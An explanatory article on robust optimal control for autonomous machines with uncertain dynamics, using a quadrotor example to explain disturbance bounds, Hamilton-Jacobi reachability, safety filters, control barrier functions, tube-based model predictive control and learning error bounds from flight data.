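# Keeping autonomous systems safe when their dynamics are uncertain: robust optimal control and its limits when the model is wrong

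## What does a safety guarantee mean when the dynamics are only partly known?

Robust optimal control is a branch of control engineering for machines whose motion no model predicts exactly. The designer starts with an approximate model, states how large its error could be, and computes a control rule that works even under the worst error in that range. When the aim is safety, the method guarantees that from certain starting conditions the machine can avoid a specified set of failures indefinitely, provided the error stays in the range. Engineers have applied the method to aircraft, drones and ground robots, including machines that learn their own controllers while they operate.

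A quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, makes a good first case if it only flies straight up and down. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, flew such vehicles in a room with the floor at 0 m and the ceiling at 2.8 m. Two numbers describe the vehicle at any moment, its altitude x₁ and its vertical velocity x₂. Together they make up the *state* x, the collection of variables that suffices to predict what happens next. The *control* u is the thrust command, from 0 (no thrust) to 1 (full thrust). The *constraint set* contains every state the vehicle may occupy, here all those with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2.8, at any velocity. The model has two lines:

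dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = k_T·u + g + k₀ + d(x)

Altitude changes at the rate given by the velocity. Velocity changes with thrust (scaled by a coefficient k_T), gravity (g = −9.8 m/s²), a constant offset k₀, and an unknown term d(x). Fisac and colleagues found k_T and k₀ by weighing the vehicle on a scale at different thrust commands and measuring how much lighter it became. Weighing the vehicle on the ground could not reveal how the rotors behave in a fast descent, which the researchers suspected differs from how they behave in a climb. Effects like that are included in d(x), the *disturbance*, which is the part of the motion that the known model does not explain.

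The general form is

dx/dt = f(x, u, d(x)),

where the designer knows the function f and does not know the function d. "Disturbance" suggests a gust from outside, but the term covers modelling error too. Fisac and colleagues treat it as deterministic, so that the same state always brings the same error. Their safety analysis never needs the value of d(x). It needs a range that contains the value, the *assumed disturbance set*, which may vary with the state. For the first flights they took ±1.5 m/s² everywhere. How to choose such a figure is a hard question in its own right.

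### States that are already lost

Suppose that, according to the model, full thrust accelerates the vehicle upwards at a net 5 m/s² (an invented figure). The vehicle is falling at 3 m/s, a speed it would reach in less than half a metre of free fall. Braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 0.9 m. At an altitude of 0.8 m, the vehicle will therefore hit the floor whatever the controller does, even though it has not yet broken any constraint.

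At 1.1 m, whether the vehicle stops in time depends on the disturbance. If the model is exact, the vehicle stops 20 cm above the floor. If d(x) is −1.5 m/s² all the way down, the net deceleration is 3.5 m/s², the braking distance grows to about 1.3 m, and the vehicle crashes. A worst-case analysis must count this state as unsafe, even though the vehicle might well avoid a crash.

According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which applies ideas from control engineering to generative AI, the basic problem of the whole field is that an action can violate no constraints now and still lead to a state where failure is unavoidable. Checking constraints only at the present moment therefore does not protect the system. The designer needs a set of states that the controller can keep the system in.

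A *robust controlled invariant set* is a set of states for which some control rule can keep a system that starts in the set inside it forever, whatever disturbance from the assumed set occurs. The *safe set* is the largest robust controlled invariant set inside the constraint set. The falling quadrotor at 1.1 m is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

Small invariant sets are easy to find. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods that supervise a robot's controller, gives the example of a robot that never moves among fixed obstacles. Its collision-free resting positions form an invariant set, but a robot that stays still is useless. The definition therefore asks for the largest invariant set, which is computed by working backwards from the failures.

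The state moves continuously, so it can leave a closed set only by crossing the boundary. Fisac and colleagues point out that, under this definition, the protective control rule therefore has to act only at the boundary. Inside the set, the vehicle can follow any command, including those from a partly trained learning algorithm.

### What goes into d(x), and what does not fit

*Model mismatch* is any difference between the model and the real system. In principle, a disturbance term can absorb all of it. Hsu and colleagues note that some model and some disturbance range will always reproduce any recorded history of a system. In their degenerate example, the next state equals the disturbance, which may be anything. This model is never wrong, but it gives the controller no influence, so no state is safe. A disturbance term therefore works well for mismatch that a fairly small disturbance range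 can cover, and kinds of mismatch differ a good deal in how large a range they need.

An assumed range of error suits unmodelled forces best. Drag, airflow near the floor or a steady draught adds some acceleration, which a range in m/s² describes directly. A model used outside the regime it was built for produces a similar error. *Uncertainty (in) modelling*, a set of online course notes, gives the example of a linear model fitted around one operating point and used far from it. The error grows with the distance from that point, which is a good reason to let the assumed range vary with the state.

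Wrong parameters can be treated as a disturbance d(x) too, with the small complication that the error may depend on the command as well as the state. Johansson, in lecture slides for a control course at KTH in Stockholm, calls this parametric uncertainty, where the structure of the model is right but some of its numbers are off. Suppose the quadrotor's motors have worn and deliver 10% less thrust than the scale indicated. The error is then 0.1·k_T·u. With the motors of the braking example, that is about 1 m/s² in hover and 1.5 m/s² at full thrust, which the vehicle needs in an emergency. A fixed range can still cover the error because u cannot exceed 1, but an estimate of d(x) formed in hover would be too optimistic for an emergency. Fisac and colleagues assume, for ease of exposition, that the effect of the disturbance does not depend on the control, and say their results adapt to the case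 where it does.

Omitted states are harder to handle. Johansson's second class, dynamic uncertainty, covers dynamics that the model leaves out, through ignorance or for simplicity. The quadrotor model assumes that thrust follows the command instantly, but real rotors take time to spin up. Two vehicles with the same altitude and velocity but different rotor speeds will accelerate differently, so the error is no longer a function of x. Treating the error as a bounded signal does not help much, because just after the command jumps from zero to full thrust, the error is as large as the full thrust, and a range that wide would leave the safe set empty.

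A better answer uses the fact that the lag is short. *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) splits a system into a slow part and a fast part, such as a robot arm and the electrical dynamics of its motors. The paper designs the safety condition on a reduced model, in which the fast part is always at equilibrium, and requires the condition to hold with a strictly positive margin. If the fast part settles exponentially and is fast enough relative to the slow one, the combined system also has a set of states within the original constraints that it never leaves. That set limits how far the fast states may stray from equilibrium, and it grows as the fast part gets faster. A certificate from a simplified model can therefore carry over to the real machine, provided it includes a margin and the motors respond quickly enough.

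Sensing error is a different problem because it affects the controller's information about the motion, not the motion itself. If the altimeter reads 30 cm too high when the falling quadrotor is at 1.1 m, the controller acts as if it were at 1.4 m, where it could still stop under the worst assumed disturbance. Hsu and colleagues use a single uncertainty variable for both dynamics and sensing, but the controller then has to act on an *information state*, which is everything it can infer from its measurements. In the worst-case version, this is a set of possible states, all of which the controller must keep safe. Fisac and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the full state with a motion-capture system, which few robots outside a laboratory have.

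Other agents can also be treated formally as disturbances. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a tutorial on computing safe sets, describes two aircraft that must stay five miles apart horizontally. One aircraft's steering is the control and the other's is the disturbance. The disturbance can be anything the other aircraft can physically do, so nobody has to guess the pilot's intentions. But the plan must then guard against a pilot who wants a collision, which is often too cautious for dealing with pedestrians or human drivers.

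### Optimal, stable and safe are different things

Control theorists pursued two other aims long before they computed safe sets. One was good performance on the *nominal* model, the designer's best single guess. The other was robust stability, which Johansson defines as stability for every system in a family of possible ones. Achieving the first does not guarantee the second, though people sometimes expect it to. A controller that is optimal for the nominal model may not tolerate even a small error in that model, as the standard example showed almost fifty years ago.

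The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is optimal for a linear system with Gaussian noise and a cost that is quadratic in the state and the control effort. It combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements, with a feedback rule that acts on the estimate. When the controller can measure the whole state and needs no filter, a theorem guarantees stability margins of 60° of phase and 6 dB of gain, a factor of two. The gain margin is how far the strength of the control can differ from the model before the system becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the equivalent limit for lag. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no such margins are guaranteed when the filter is in the loop.

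The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, of which the controller measures one. Doyle multiplies the effect of the control by a factor m, which the designer believes to be 1. The optimal design has a feedback gain a = 2 + √(4 + q) and a filter gain b = 2 + √(4 + σ), where q is the weight on state errors and σ the intensity of the noise that drives the system. Stability requires

1 + (1 − m)·a·b > 0,

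so m must stay below 1 + 1/(ab). Both gains exceed 4, which means that no choice of q and σ lets this controller survive an actuator even 6.25% stronger than modelled. With both gains near 10,000 the tolerance falls to about one part in a hundred million. The controller is still optimal, on the model. Doyle adds that the margins shrink when the designer penalises control effort less or assumes more noise, and engineers of the day often used both as rules of thumb for making a design less sensitive.

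Doyle's result shows that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins, but individual controllers can still be robust. He advised testing the margins of each design and suggested designing the filter with fictitious noise to improve them. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, computed noise-optimal LQG controllers for the mirror alignment of the LIGO observatory and got phase margins below 10°, where engineers usually want at least 30°. They had to put an explicit bound on the peak of the closed-loop response to get usable controllers. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) contains a discrete-time example whose tolerance for excess gain can be made arbitrarily small, even with the full state available.

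Never breaking a constraint is a third aim, and neither of the other two guarantees it. One of the heights that Fisac and colleagues asked their quadrotor to hold was 0.1 m. At that height, a stable controller that dips 20 cm below its target before settling would fly the quadrotor into the floor. A quadrotor that keeps moving between 1 m and 2 m is safe but never settles. Stability and safety can occur together, and Hsu and colleagues count a region as a safe set if it contains no failure and every path that starts in it stays there and converges to a hover.

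Combining the aims takes deliberate work even for linear systems. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) derives the optimal controller among the linear ones that respect the constraints everywhere. That controller is optimal for a modified system, so the classical margins do not automatically carry over, and the paper designs a separate controller to certify them.

### An if-then statement

The results in this field nearly all have the same logical shape:

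If d(x) lies in the assumed disturbance set at every state x, then from any state in the safe set some control rule keeps the system inside the constraint set for all time.

It is easy to overlook that the guarantee assumes the vehicle starts in the safe set, the controller knows the state and the motors carry out its commands. Hsu and colleagues point to these conditions in answering the common complaint that such work promises "absolute safety". They compare the conditions to a self-driving car's operational design domain, which is the roads, weather and traffic it was designed for. A worst-case guarantee has no exceptions when its assumptions hold. A probabilistic guarantee is weaker because it permits a small chance of failure even then.

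The mathematics behind a safety guarantee proves that a system stays safe if certain assumptions about air, motors and other people hold. It cannot establish those assumptions, so the evidence for them has to come from measurement. Fisac and colleagues showed this with a light quadrotor. They assumed disturbances within ±2 m/s², a range amply wide for ordinary flight, and then switched on a fan near the floor that the model did not include. With only the precomputed safe set to protect it, the vehicle hit the ground repeatedly. The theorem was still true, but its assumption about disturbances no longer held in that room.

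## How does robust optimal control find the states that can be kept safe?

Robust optimal control finds the safe set by treating the problem as a game between the controller and an imaginary opponent, who always chooses the worst disturbance in the assumed range. If the controller can keep the quadrotor off the floor from a given state against that opponent, it can also do so against any real gust or modelling error in that range. Trial flights cannot establish the safe set, because some of the assumed disturbances may never occur during testing.

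### A game over the smallest margin

To score the game, Fisac and colleagues choose a function l(x) that is zero or positive exactly when the state x satisfies the constraints. For the quadrotor in its room, l can be the distance to the nearer of the floor and ceiling, l(x) = min(x₁, 2.8 − x₁). A flight's score is the smallest value of l along it. A flight that scores 0.3 m came within 30 cm of the floor or ceiling at its closest, and a negative score means a crash.

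The controller maximises this score and the opponent minimises it. The *safety value* V(x) is the score when the system starts in state x and both play perfectly. The safe set is all states with V(x) ≥ 0.

Whether the vehicle crashes is a yes-or-no question, so Bansal and colleagues call the problem a game of kind. Scoring the margin turns it into a game of degree, whose outcome is a number. The sign of that number still shows whether the vehicle crashes, and because the number varies smoothly over most of the state space, a differential equation can describe it.

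The outcome can depend on which player gets to react to the other. In the standard formulation, the opponent picks the disturbance at each instant knowing the command that the controller has just given. It cannot see future commands, so if two sequences of commands agree up to some moment, its responses must agree up to that moment too. Control theorists call this a *non-anticipative strategy*. Wind does not react to motor commands, but Bansal and colleagues justify giving the opponent this advantage on the grounds that a guarantee has to hold even if the worst possible disturbance for the controller's choice happens to occur.

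The order in which the controller and the disturbance act can matter. Suppose a cart's motor has only two settings, forward and reverse, and a wiring fault may swap them at any instant. The cart always moves the wrong way if the fault can respond to the command, but always moves the right way if the controller can respond to the fault. The order doesn't matter for the quadrotor, because thrust and disturbance add together. Fisac and colleagues note that when the two effects are separate like this, the value is the same whichever acts last.

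### The equation for the safety value

Looking at all possible futures at once would be hopeless, but looking one step ahead is enough. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write the rule for a system that moves in discrete steps:

V(x) = min { l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) },

where x′ is the state that follows from x under command u and disturbance d. The smallest margin from here on is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next state on, whichever is less. The order of the max and the min gives the disturbance its last word.

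The continuous version follows when the time step δ becomes very short. Suppose the game ends at a time T, so that the value V(x, t) also depends on the current time t. Over one short step the value changes by about δ·(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f), where ∇V is the gradient of V with respect to the state and f is the model of the motion. Put this into the one-step rule, subtract V from both sides and let δ shrink, and the result is the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality*:

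min { l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) } = 0,

with V(x, T) = l(x). *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the method of finding safe sets by solving it.

Despite its name, the variational inequality is an equation. It requires two expressions to be non-negative and at least one of them to be zero. The first, l(x) − V, cannot be negative because the value is the smallest margin over a period that includes the present, so it never exceeds the current margin. In the other expression, ∇V·f is the rate at which the value changes because the state moves. The controller picks the command that makes this rate as high as possible, and the opponent picks the disturbance that makes it as low as possible. The term ∂V/∂t is the rate at which the value changes because the deadline approaches. It is never negative, since less remaining time means fewer chances to crash. At time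 T, no time is left, so the value equals the current margin.

If V is smaller than l, the worst moment is still to come. The second expression must then be zero, so under perfect play the value stays constant until that moment. If V equals l, the worst moment is now, and the value may rise afterward.

Guaranteeing safety for all time requires a game with no end time. Fisac and colleagues explain that as T grows, V stops depending on t inside the safe set, provided that set is not empty. The term ∂V/∂t then disappears, leaving a single function V(x).

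V often has kinks, where it has no gradient. In the room, there is one at 1.4 m, where a hovering quadrotor is equally far from the floor and ceiling, so moving either way shrinks the margin. Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025) explain in *Viscosity CBFs* that the equation often has no solution that is smooth everywhere, and can have several if it only has to hold almost everywhere. Mathematicians therefore use *viscosity solutions*. At a kink, they test the equation on smooth functions that touch V from above or below, and require an inequality in each case. Games like this one have exactly one viscosity solution.

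### The falling quadrotor, solved by hand

Without the ceiling, the quadrotor game has a solution that fits on one line. Keep the invented figure of 5 m/s² for the net upward acceleration at full thrust, and let the disturbance be anything between −D and +D. While the vehicle falls, more upward acceleration is always better for it. The controller's best command is therefore full thrust throughout, and the opponent's best reply is −D throughout. A gust that varies can do no more harm than a steady one at the limit. What remains is braking at a constant 5 − D, and the smallest margin is the height left when the vehicle stops. For a fall at speed v,

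V = height − v²/(2(5 − D)).

A vehicle that is hovering or rising has its smallest margin now, so V is just its height. The vehicle needs V ≥ 0, which at 2 m/s gives these illustrative figures:

| Assumed disturbance D (m/s²) | Braking left in the worst case (m/s²) | Height needed at 2 m/s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.00 |

Doubling D from 1.5 to 3 m/s² adds 43 cm, and raising it from 3 to 4.5 m/s² adds three metres, which is more than the height of the room. For D above 5 m/s², the opponent can pull the vehicle down even when it is at full thrust. No starting height then keeps the vehicle safe forever, so the safe set is empty.

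The formula also passes the test of the equation. In a fall, V drops by one metre for every metre of height lost and rises by v/(5 − D) for every m/s of upward velocity gained. Under full thrust and disturbance d it therefore changes at the rate

−v + v(5 + d)/(5 − D).

When the disturbance takes its worst-case value, d = −D, the two terms cancel and V's rate of change is zero, as the equation requires while the worst moment is still ahead. If the disturbance is less harmful, V rises. For example, with D = 1.5, a fall at 2 m/s and no disturbance, V rises at almost 0.9 m/s.

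### From the value to a controller

Solving the game also yields a control rule. The *safe policy* is the command that wins the max-min in the equation:

u*(x) = the u that maximises min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d).

The optimal control action raises V as fast as the controller can guarantee, or at least keeps V from decreasing. For the falling quadrotor, that action is full thrust.

Nobody wants a quadrotor that follows this rule all the time, because it would do nothing except stay away from surfaces. Fisac and colleagues combine it with an arbitrary task controller in a *safety filter*:

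- if V(x) > 0, pass on the task controller's command;
- otherwise, apply u*(x).

The filter thus acts only at the boundary of the safe set. It could intervene more gently by applying the command closest to the requested one among those that do not let V fall. Fisac and colleagues preferred the full safe action because it increases the safety value the most, and that reserve is useful if the model turns out to be inaccurate.

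Their first flight test paired the filter with a very poor task controller, whose feedback gains all started at zero. The controller had to learn to fly a Pelican quadrotor vertically by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a controller by trial and error. The quadrotor's onboard software kept it stable sideways, and the target height switched between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The safety controller came from a game solved in advance under the ±1.5 m/s² bound, which the researchers kept fixed throughout the flight.

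With all gains at zero, the learning controller commanded no thrust, and the quadrotor dropped. When it reached the boundary of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor came to a hover a short distance above the floor. It stayed there for a while as the two controllers alternated rapidly. The filter also slowed the learning, because the algorithm could learn only from the results of its own commands, and the filter kept replacing them. After about 40 seconds, the learning controller got the quadrotor to climb towards its target. The quadrotor never hit the floor, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the target, with the filter stepping in only during the steep descents.

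This flight is good evidence that the filter can protect a physical machine from a useless controller, but weaker evidence that 1.5 m/s² was the right bound. A single flight could have succeeded even if the bound was much wider than necessary, or too narrow somewhere the vehicle never went.

This rapid alternation, called *chattering*, follows from the switching rule. Suppose the learning controller cuts the thrust at the boundary. The filter applies full thrust, and because the real disturbance is milder than the worst case, V rises just above zero. The filter then returns control to the learning controller, the thrust drops again, and the vehicle slides down along the boundary in a series of jerks.

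More seriously, switching at V = 0 requires the filter to react instantly, but real controllers update at intervals. For a quadrotor in free fall at 2 m/s, with the figures above and D = 1.5, V falls by about 16 cm in 20 milliseconds. If V is 5 cm at one update, the state may already be outside the safe set at the next. Engineers therefore usually switch a little early, at some V = ε that they tune by hand.

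Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, calculates how early the safety filter must take over from the task controller. For one control interval, he assumes that both the disturbance and the control push the system toward the unsafe region, since the task controller might choose the most dangerous action. He expands the unsafe region to include every state from which the system could then reach it within that interval, and the filter acts at the edge of the enlarged region. In a simulation of a small car among round obstacles, with updates every 0.2 seconds, the ordinary filter reacted too late and the car hit an obstacle, while the early filter avoided the collision. The simulation assumed perfect sensing and an exact model, so it shows the effect of timing alone.

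### Computing the value on a grid

V has a simple formula in the quadrotor game only because the worst disturbance stays the same throughout a fall. For most systems, no such formula exists, and a computer has to find V numerically.

The usual method covers the state space with a grid and stores one value for each grid point, starting with V = l, the value when no time is left. The program then works backwards through time in small steps. At each point it estimates the gradient from the neighbouring points, finds the best command and the worst disturbance for that gradient, and updates the value. Values turn negative early at states where a crash is unavoidable within a tenth of a second, and later at states where the unavoidable crash is further off. Eventually the values stop changing, which for Borquez's car happened after a horizon of one second. Fisac and colleagues stored the final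 values and safe policy as tables, so the filter only had to look up an entry during flight.

The method's main weakness is the size of its grid. With 100 points per variable, the quadrotor's altitude and velocity need 10,000 points. Borquez's car has three variables, two for position and one for heading, and at a resolution of 2 cm and 2° its grid has 101 × 281 × 181 points, or about 5.1 million. Six variables at 100 points each would need a trillion points and about eight terabytes to store V once. A full model of a quadrotor's position, velocity, orientation and rotation has twelve variables and would need 10²⁴ points. Every extra variable multiplies the work by the same factor, so faster computers can handle only one or two more. Sharpless, Chow and Herbert (2024), in *Conservative Linear Envelopes for Nonlinear, High-Dimensional, Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, put the practical limit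 at six variables for methods that neither split the system up nor give up the guarantee of erring on the side of safety.

Splitting a model into smaller pieces works when parts of the system interact only loosely. Fisac and colleagues did this when they analysed vertical flight alone and left sideways motion to another controller. Bansal and colleagues describe a more general technique that works even when the pieces share some variables or commands. It gives exact results for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. If no exact split exists, the designer can treat some of the variables that prevent it as disturbances. The result is still safe but more cautious than necessary.

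For linear systems, the Hopf formula gives the value at any single state without a grid, and researchers have used it on systems with up to 4,096 variables. Real robots are rarely linear, so Sharpless and colleagues replace the nonlinear model with a linear one, bound the difference between the two, and give that difference to the opponent as an additional disturbance. A controller that can beat the opponent in the linear game can then also beat it under the true nonlinear dynamics. The additional disturbance makes the opponent stronger and the safe set smaller, especially where the linear model fits badly. Sharpless and colleagues applied the method to a simulated chase among five cars with fifteen variables in total.

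Neural networks can approximate V for much larger systems, though an approximation does not inherit the guarantee of the exact solution.

### Control barrier functions

Many engineers avoid solving the game. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) surveys 182 papers from ten years of conference sessions on the subject. Besides reachability, the recurring tools in these papers include control barrier functions and model predictive control. Both can guarantee that a system stays within its constraints, and both need less computation beforehand than solving the game, but they have other drawbacks.

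A *control barrier function* h(x) is non-negative on some chosen set of acceptable states and satisfies

max over u of min over d of ∇h·f(x, u, d) ≥ −α(h(x))

throughout that set. Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for instance α(h) = γh with a positive constant γ. The inequality says that some command can always hold the decrease of h below a limit. The limit is generous deep inside the set and shrinks to zero at the edge, so the controller can always stop the state from crossing. With α(h) = γh, h never falls faster than an exponential decay at rate γ.

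At every update, the filter then picks the command within the limit that is closest to the task controller's request. If the command enters the model linearly, this is a small quadratic optimisation problem that a computer can solve very quickly.

Take V from the braking example as the barrier function, with D = 1.5 and γ = 5 per second. For a quadrotor falling at 2 m/s, the inequality works out as

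requested upward acceleration ≥ 5 − 8.75·V,

in m/s², with V in metres. At a height of 1.57 m, V is 1 m and the task controller may still accelerate downwards at 3.75 m/s². At 0.97 m it must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. At 0.57 m, V is zero and only full thrust remains. The switching filter would permit free fall all the way to 0.57 m and then demand full thrust at once.

Hirsch and colleagues regard this gradual approach as the main advantage of barrier functions. They point out that an older result, Nagumo's theorem, is enough if a designer only wants to certify that a set is invariant. Barrier functions also limit how fast the system may approach the edge. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) makes the corresponding criticism of reachability, that the safe policy never allows V to decrease. That policy would be far too cautious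 in the interior, so designers use it only near the boundary and have to accept the abrupt switch.

Finding the barrier function h is the hard part. In reachability, once the designer has chosen l, there is only one possible V, and a program can compute it. A system may have many barrier functions, however, and no standard method produces a good one. A valid but poorly chosen h protects only part of the safe set.

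Oh and colleagues show how much of the safe set a hand-derived barrier function can miss. They compared one with the exact safe set, computed on a grid, for an inverted pendulum that a motor of limited strength must keep within 60° of upright while a disturbance pushes on it. From their formulas, one can calculate how fast the pendulum can safely swing through upright. The hand-derived function certifies speeds up to about 1 rad/s, while a direct braking calculation, with the motor at full strength and the worst disturbance, gives about 3 rad/s. The results differ because the hand derivation assumes that the motor can brake no harder at any angle than it can at 60°, where gravity pulls hardest. This simplifies the algebra but ignores most of the motor's braking ability near upright.

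A function that ignores the limits of the motor is worse, because it may certify states that cannot be saved. The same comparison included a barrier function from earlier work that assumed no limit on the control. Oh and colleagues say this function is not valid once the limit applies. It still kept the pendulum safe in all 20 test runs, under disturbances computed to be as harmful as possible, so a clean test record does not prove that a barrier function is valid.

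The two approaches are closely related. Oh and colleagues proved that in discrete time the safety value V is itself a valid barrier function under disturbances and covers the entire safe set. For continuous systems without disturbances, Hirsch and colleagues proved that the barrier functions, if allowed to have kinks, are exactly the time-independent solutions of a modified avoidance game. A designer who has the computing power to find V can therefore have both the largest safe set and the smooth intervention.

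Smoothness can matter a lot when V is only approximate. Oh and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and a neural approximation of V, and pushed it with forces of up to 50 newtons chosen to make it fall. The robot stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials without a filter, 38% with a filter that switched at the last moment, and 100% with the barrier-style filter. Switching late left no room for errors in the approximation, and the chattering it caused often kept the robot from getting anywhere. These problems are less serious on small systems, where a grid gives V almost exactly.

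### Tubes around a plan

*Model predictive control* computes safety only along one planned path. At every update, the controller uses its model to plan a sequence of commands over a short horizon, carries out the first command, measures the new state and plans again. It handles constraints and performance in the same optimisation, which makes it attractive for systems with too many variables for a grid.

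A two-second plan for the quadrotor may satisfy every constraint and still end in a dive from which the vehicle cannot recover, so the plan's final state needs its own constraint. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that predictive control depends on an invariant set for its final state, that a safety filter depends on a valid barrier function, and that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can compute both. The terminal set can be small and easy to find, such as a neighbourhood of a hover, because the plan only has to reach it.

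*Robust tracking MPC for perturbed nonlinear systems* (Polver, Limon and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of adding robustness. Min-max control looks for commands that satisfy the constraints under every possible disturbance and optimises worst-case performance. Tube-based control optimises performance for the case without disturbances and adds a feedback rule that pulls the real system back towards the plan. The designer works out how far disturbances can still push the system off the plan, and the resulting band of possible states around the planned path is the tube. The planner then uses constraints tightened enough to keep the whole tube within the original limits. *Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control using Bilinear Koopman Realizations with Proportional Error Bounds* (2026) gives the guarantee that if the system starts inside the tube and the plan meets the tightened constraints,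 every real trajectory meets the original ones.

In the quadrotor example, again with invented figures, suppose the feedback adds 10 m/s² of acceleration for each metre of altitude error, with just enough damping to prevent overshoot. A disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² can then push the vehicle at most 15 cm off its plan, so the planned altitude must stay at least 15 cm above the floor. The feedback can also use up to 1.9 m/s² of the 5 m/s² of braking, which leaves 3.1 m/s² for the plan. Stopping from 2 m/s therefore takes 0.65 m on the plan plus the 15 cm margin, or 0.80 m in all. Under the exact game, the vehicle needs 0.57 m for the same disturbances. The extra 23 cm is needed because the designer fixed the feedback rule in advance, without regard to how close the floor is.

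Polver and colleagues note that tubes computed beforehand are often more conservative than those the controller adjusts while planning, but that adjusting them makes the optimisation harder. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) lists balancing caution, performance and computing effort among the open challenges of the approach. According to *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (2026), many methods fix the feedback rule because optimising it directly together with the plan usually gives a non-convex problem, in which a solver can get stuck on a poor solution. The paper instead uses a linear model that changes over time to describe motion around the plan. A suitable choice of variables then makes the search for the feedback convex, and graphics processors can complete it for large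 systems within milliseconds.

Some designs use the game to build the tube. Bansal and colleagues describe FaSTrack, in which a fast planner uses a very simple model and a tracking controller makes the real vehicle follow the plan. The game concerns the distance between the vehicle and the plan. The opponent controls both the wind and the planner's moves, and the solution gives the largest distance that can ever occur. The planner enlarges every obstacle by that distance and can replan in real time because the slow calculation is done before the flight. In the demonstration, a quadrotor model with ten state variables followed a three-dimensional path from a standard planner.

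## Where does the assumed range of model error come from, and what does its size cost?

Setting the range of model error too wide reduces the space in which the vehicle can operate. In the braking example, tripling the range multiplied the height needed by seven. If the range is too narrow, the computed safe set is large, but the real vehicle may be unable to stay in it. Fisac and colleagues conclude that the range should be as tight as possible while still containing the true error. Nobody can check everywhere that the range contains the true error, because the true error is unknown.

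If the range is too wide, the vehicle stays farther from the floor than it needs to, and its owner notices on the first day. But a range that is too narrow may go unnoticed until the vehicle reaches a state where the error outside that range matters.

In the simplest method, an engineer picks a fixed number, as Fisac and colleagues did with ±1.5 m/s². This requires no flight data, so it suits a machine that has never flown, but the number has to cover the largest error anywhere in the state space. If the model errs by 1.5 m/s² just above the floor and by 0.2 m/s² everywhere else, the vehicle still has to fly near the ceiling as if the error there could be 1.5 m/s².

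### Fitting the range to flight data

Flight data can show how accurate the model is in different states. At each moment the computer measures the acceleration, subtracts the model's prediction for the current thrust, and records the difference as a measurement of d(x). If the model predicts 1.0 m/s² upwards and the vehicle accelerates at only 0.2 m/s², the disturbance at that state is −0.8 m/s².

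*Gaussian process regression* extends such scattered measurements to states that the vehicle has not visited. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite set of points have a joint Gaussian distribution. The designer has to choose how closely the errors at two states x and x′ are related. Fisac and colleagues used the squared-exponential form, which for a single variable is

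k(x, x′) = σ_f² · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

Here σ_f is the typical size of the error, and the length scale ℓ is the distance over which the error stays similar. After one measurement m at state x₁, with measurement noise of variance σ_n², the estimate at any other state x has

mean = k(x, x₁) · m / (σ_f² + σ_n²),

variance σ² = σ_f² − k(x, x₁)² / (σ_f² + σ_n²).

With many measurements, matrices replace the fractions. The assumed range at x is then the mean ± zσ, with z = 1.96 for 95% coverage.

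Suppose the measurement of −0.8 m/s² came from an altitude of 1 m. With invented values of σ_f = 1 m/s², σ_n = 0.2 m/s² and ℓ = 0.3 m, and leaving velocity aside, the ranges are:

| Altitude (m) | Mean (m/s²) | 95% range (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.77 | −1.15 to −0.38 |
| 0.7 | −0.47 | −2.04 to 1.11 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | −1.97 to 1.95 |

At 0.1 m the range is almost as wide as it was before the vehicle flew. That width comes from σ_f, which the program picks, along with ℓ, to fit the data collected so far. So even in places the vehicle has never visited, the width of the range depends on data collected elsewhere.

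This went wrong for a few seconds in the second flight test by Fisac and colleagues. The Pelican started with the engineer's guess of ±1.5 m/s² everywhere and, after 10 seconds of flight, switched to a 95% range from a Gaussian process. Recomputing the safe set took about two seconds. The new set was too large, and the engineer's guess would have been safer until the next update. The vehicle soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new range, and an online check of the model overrode the task controller and kept the vehicle away from the floor. A third set, based on 20 seconds of data, was smaller than the second but larger than the first, and with it the vehicle could follow its target again.

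### Coverage at one state and coverage along a path

If the Gaussian process describes the error well, a 95% range contains the true error at any one state with 95% probability. But a flight passes through many states. If the errors at 20 of them were independent, the range would contain all 20 with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Errors at neighbouring altitudes are usually similar, as the length scale assumes. If all 20 errors rose and fell together, a miss at one state would be a miss at all, and the joint coverage would be 95%. If no two misses ever coincided, the twenty 5% chances would add up to 100%, and the range would always fail somewhere. The joint coverage can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 95%, depending on the correlation. It is hard to calculate, and Fisac and colleagues noted that numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once, which is very few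 for the whole boundary of a safe set.

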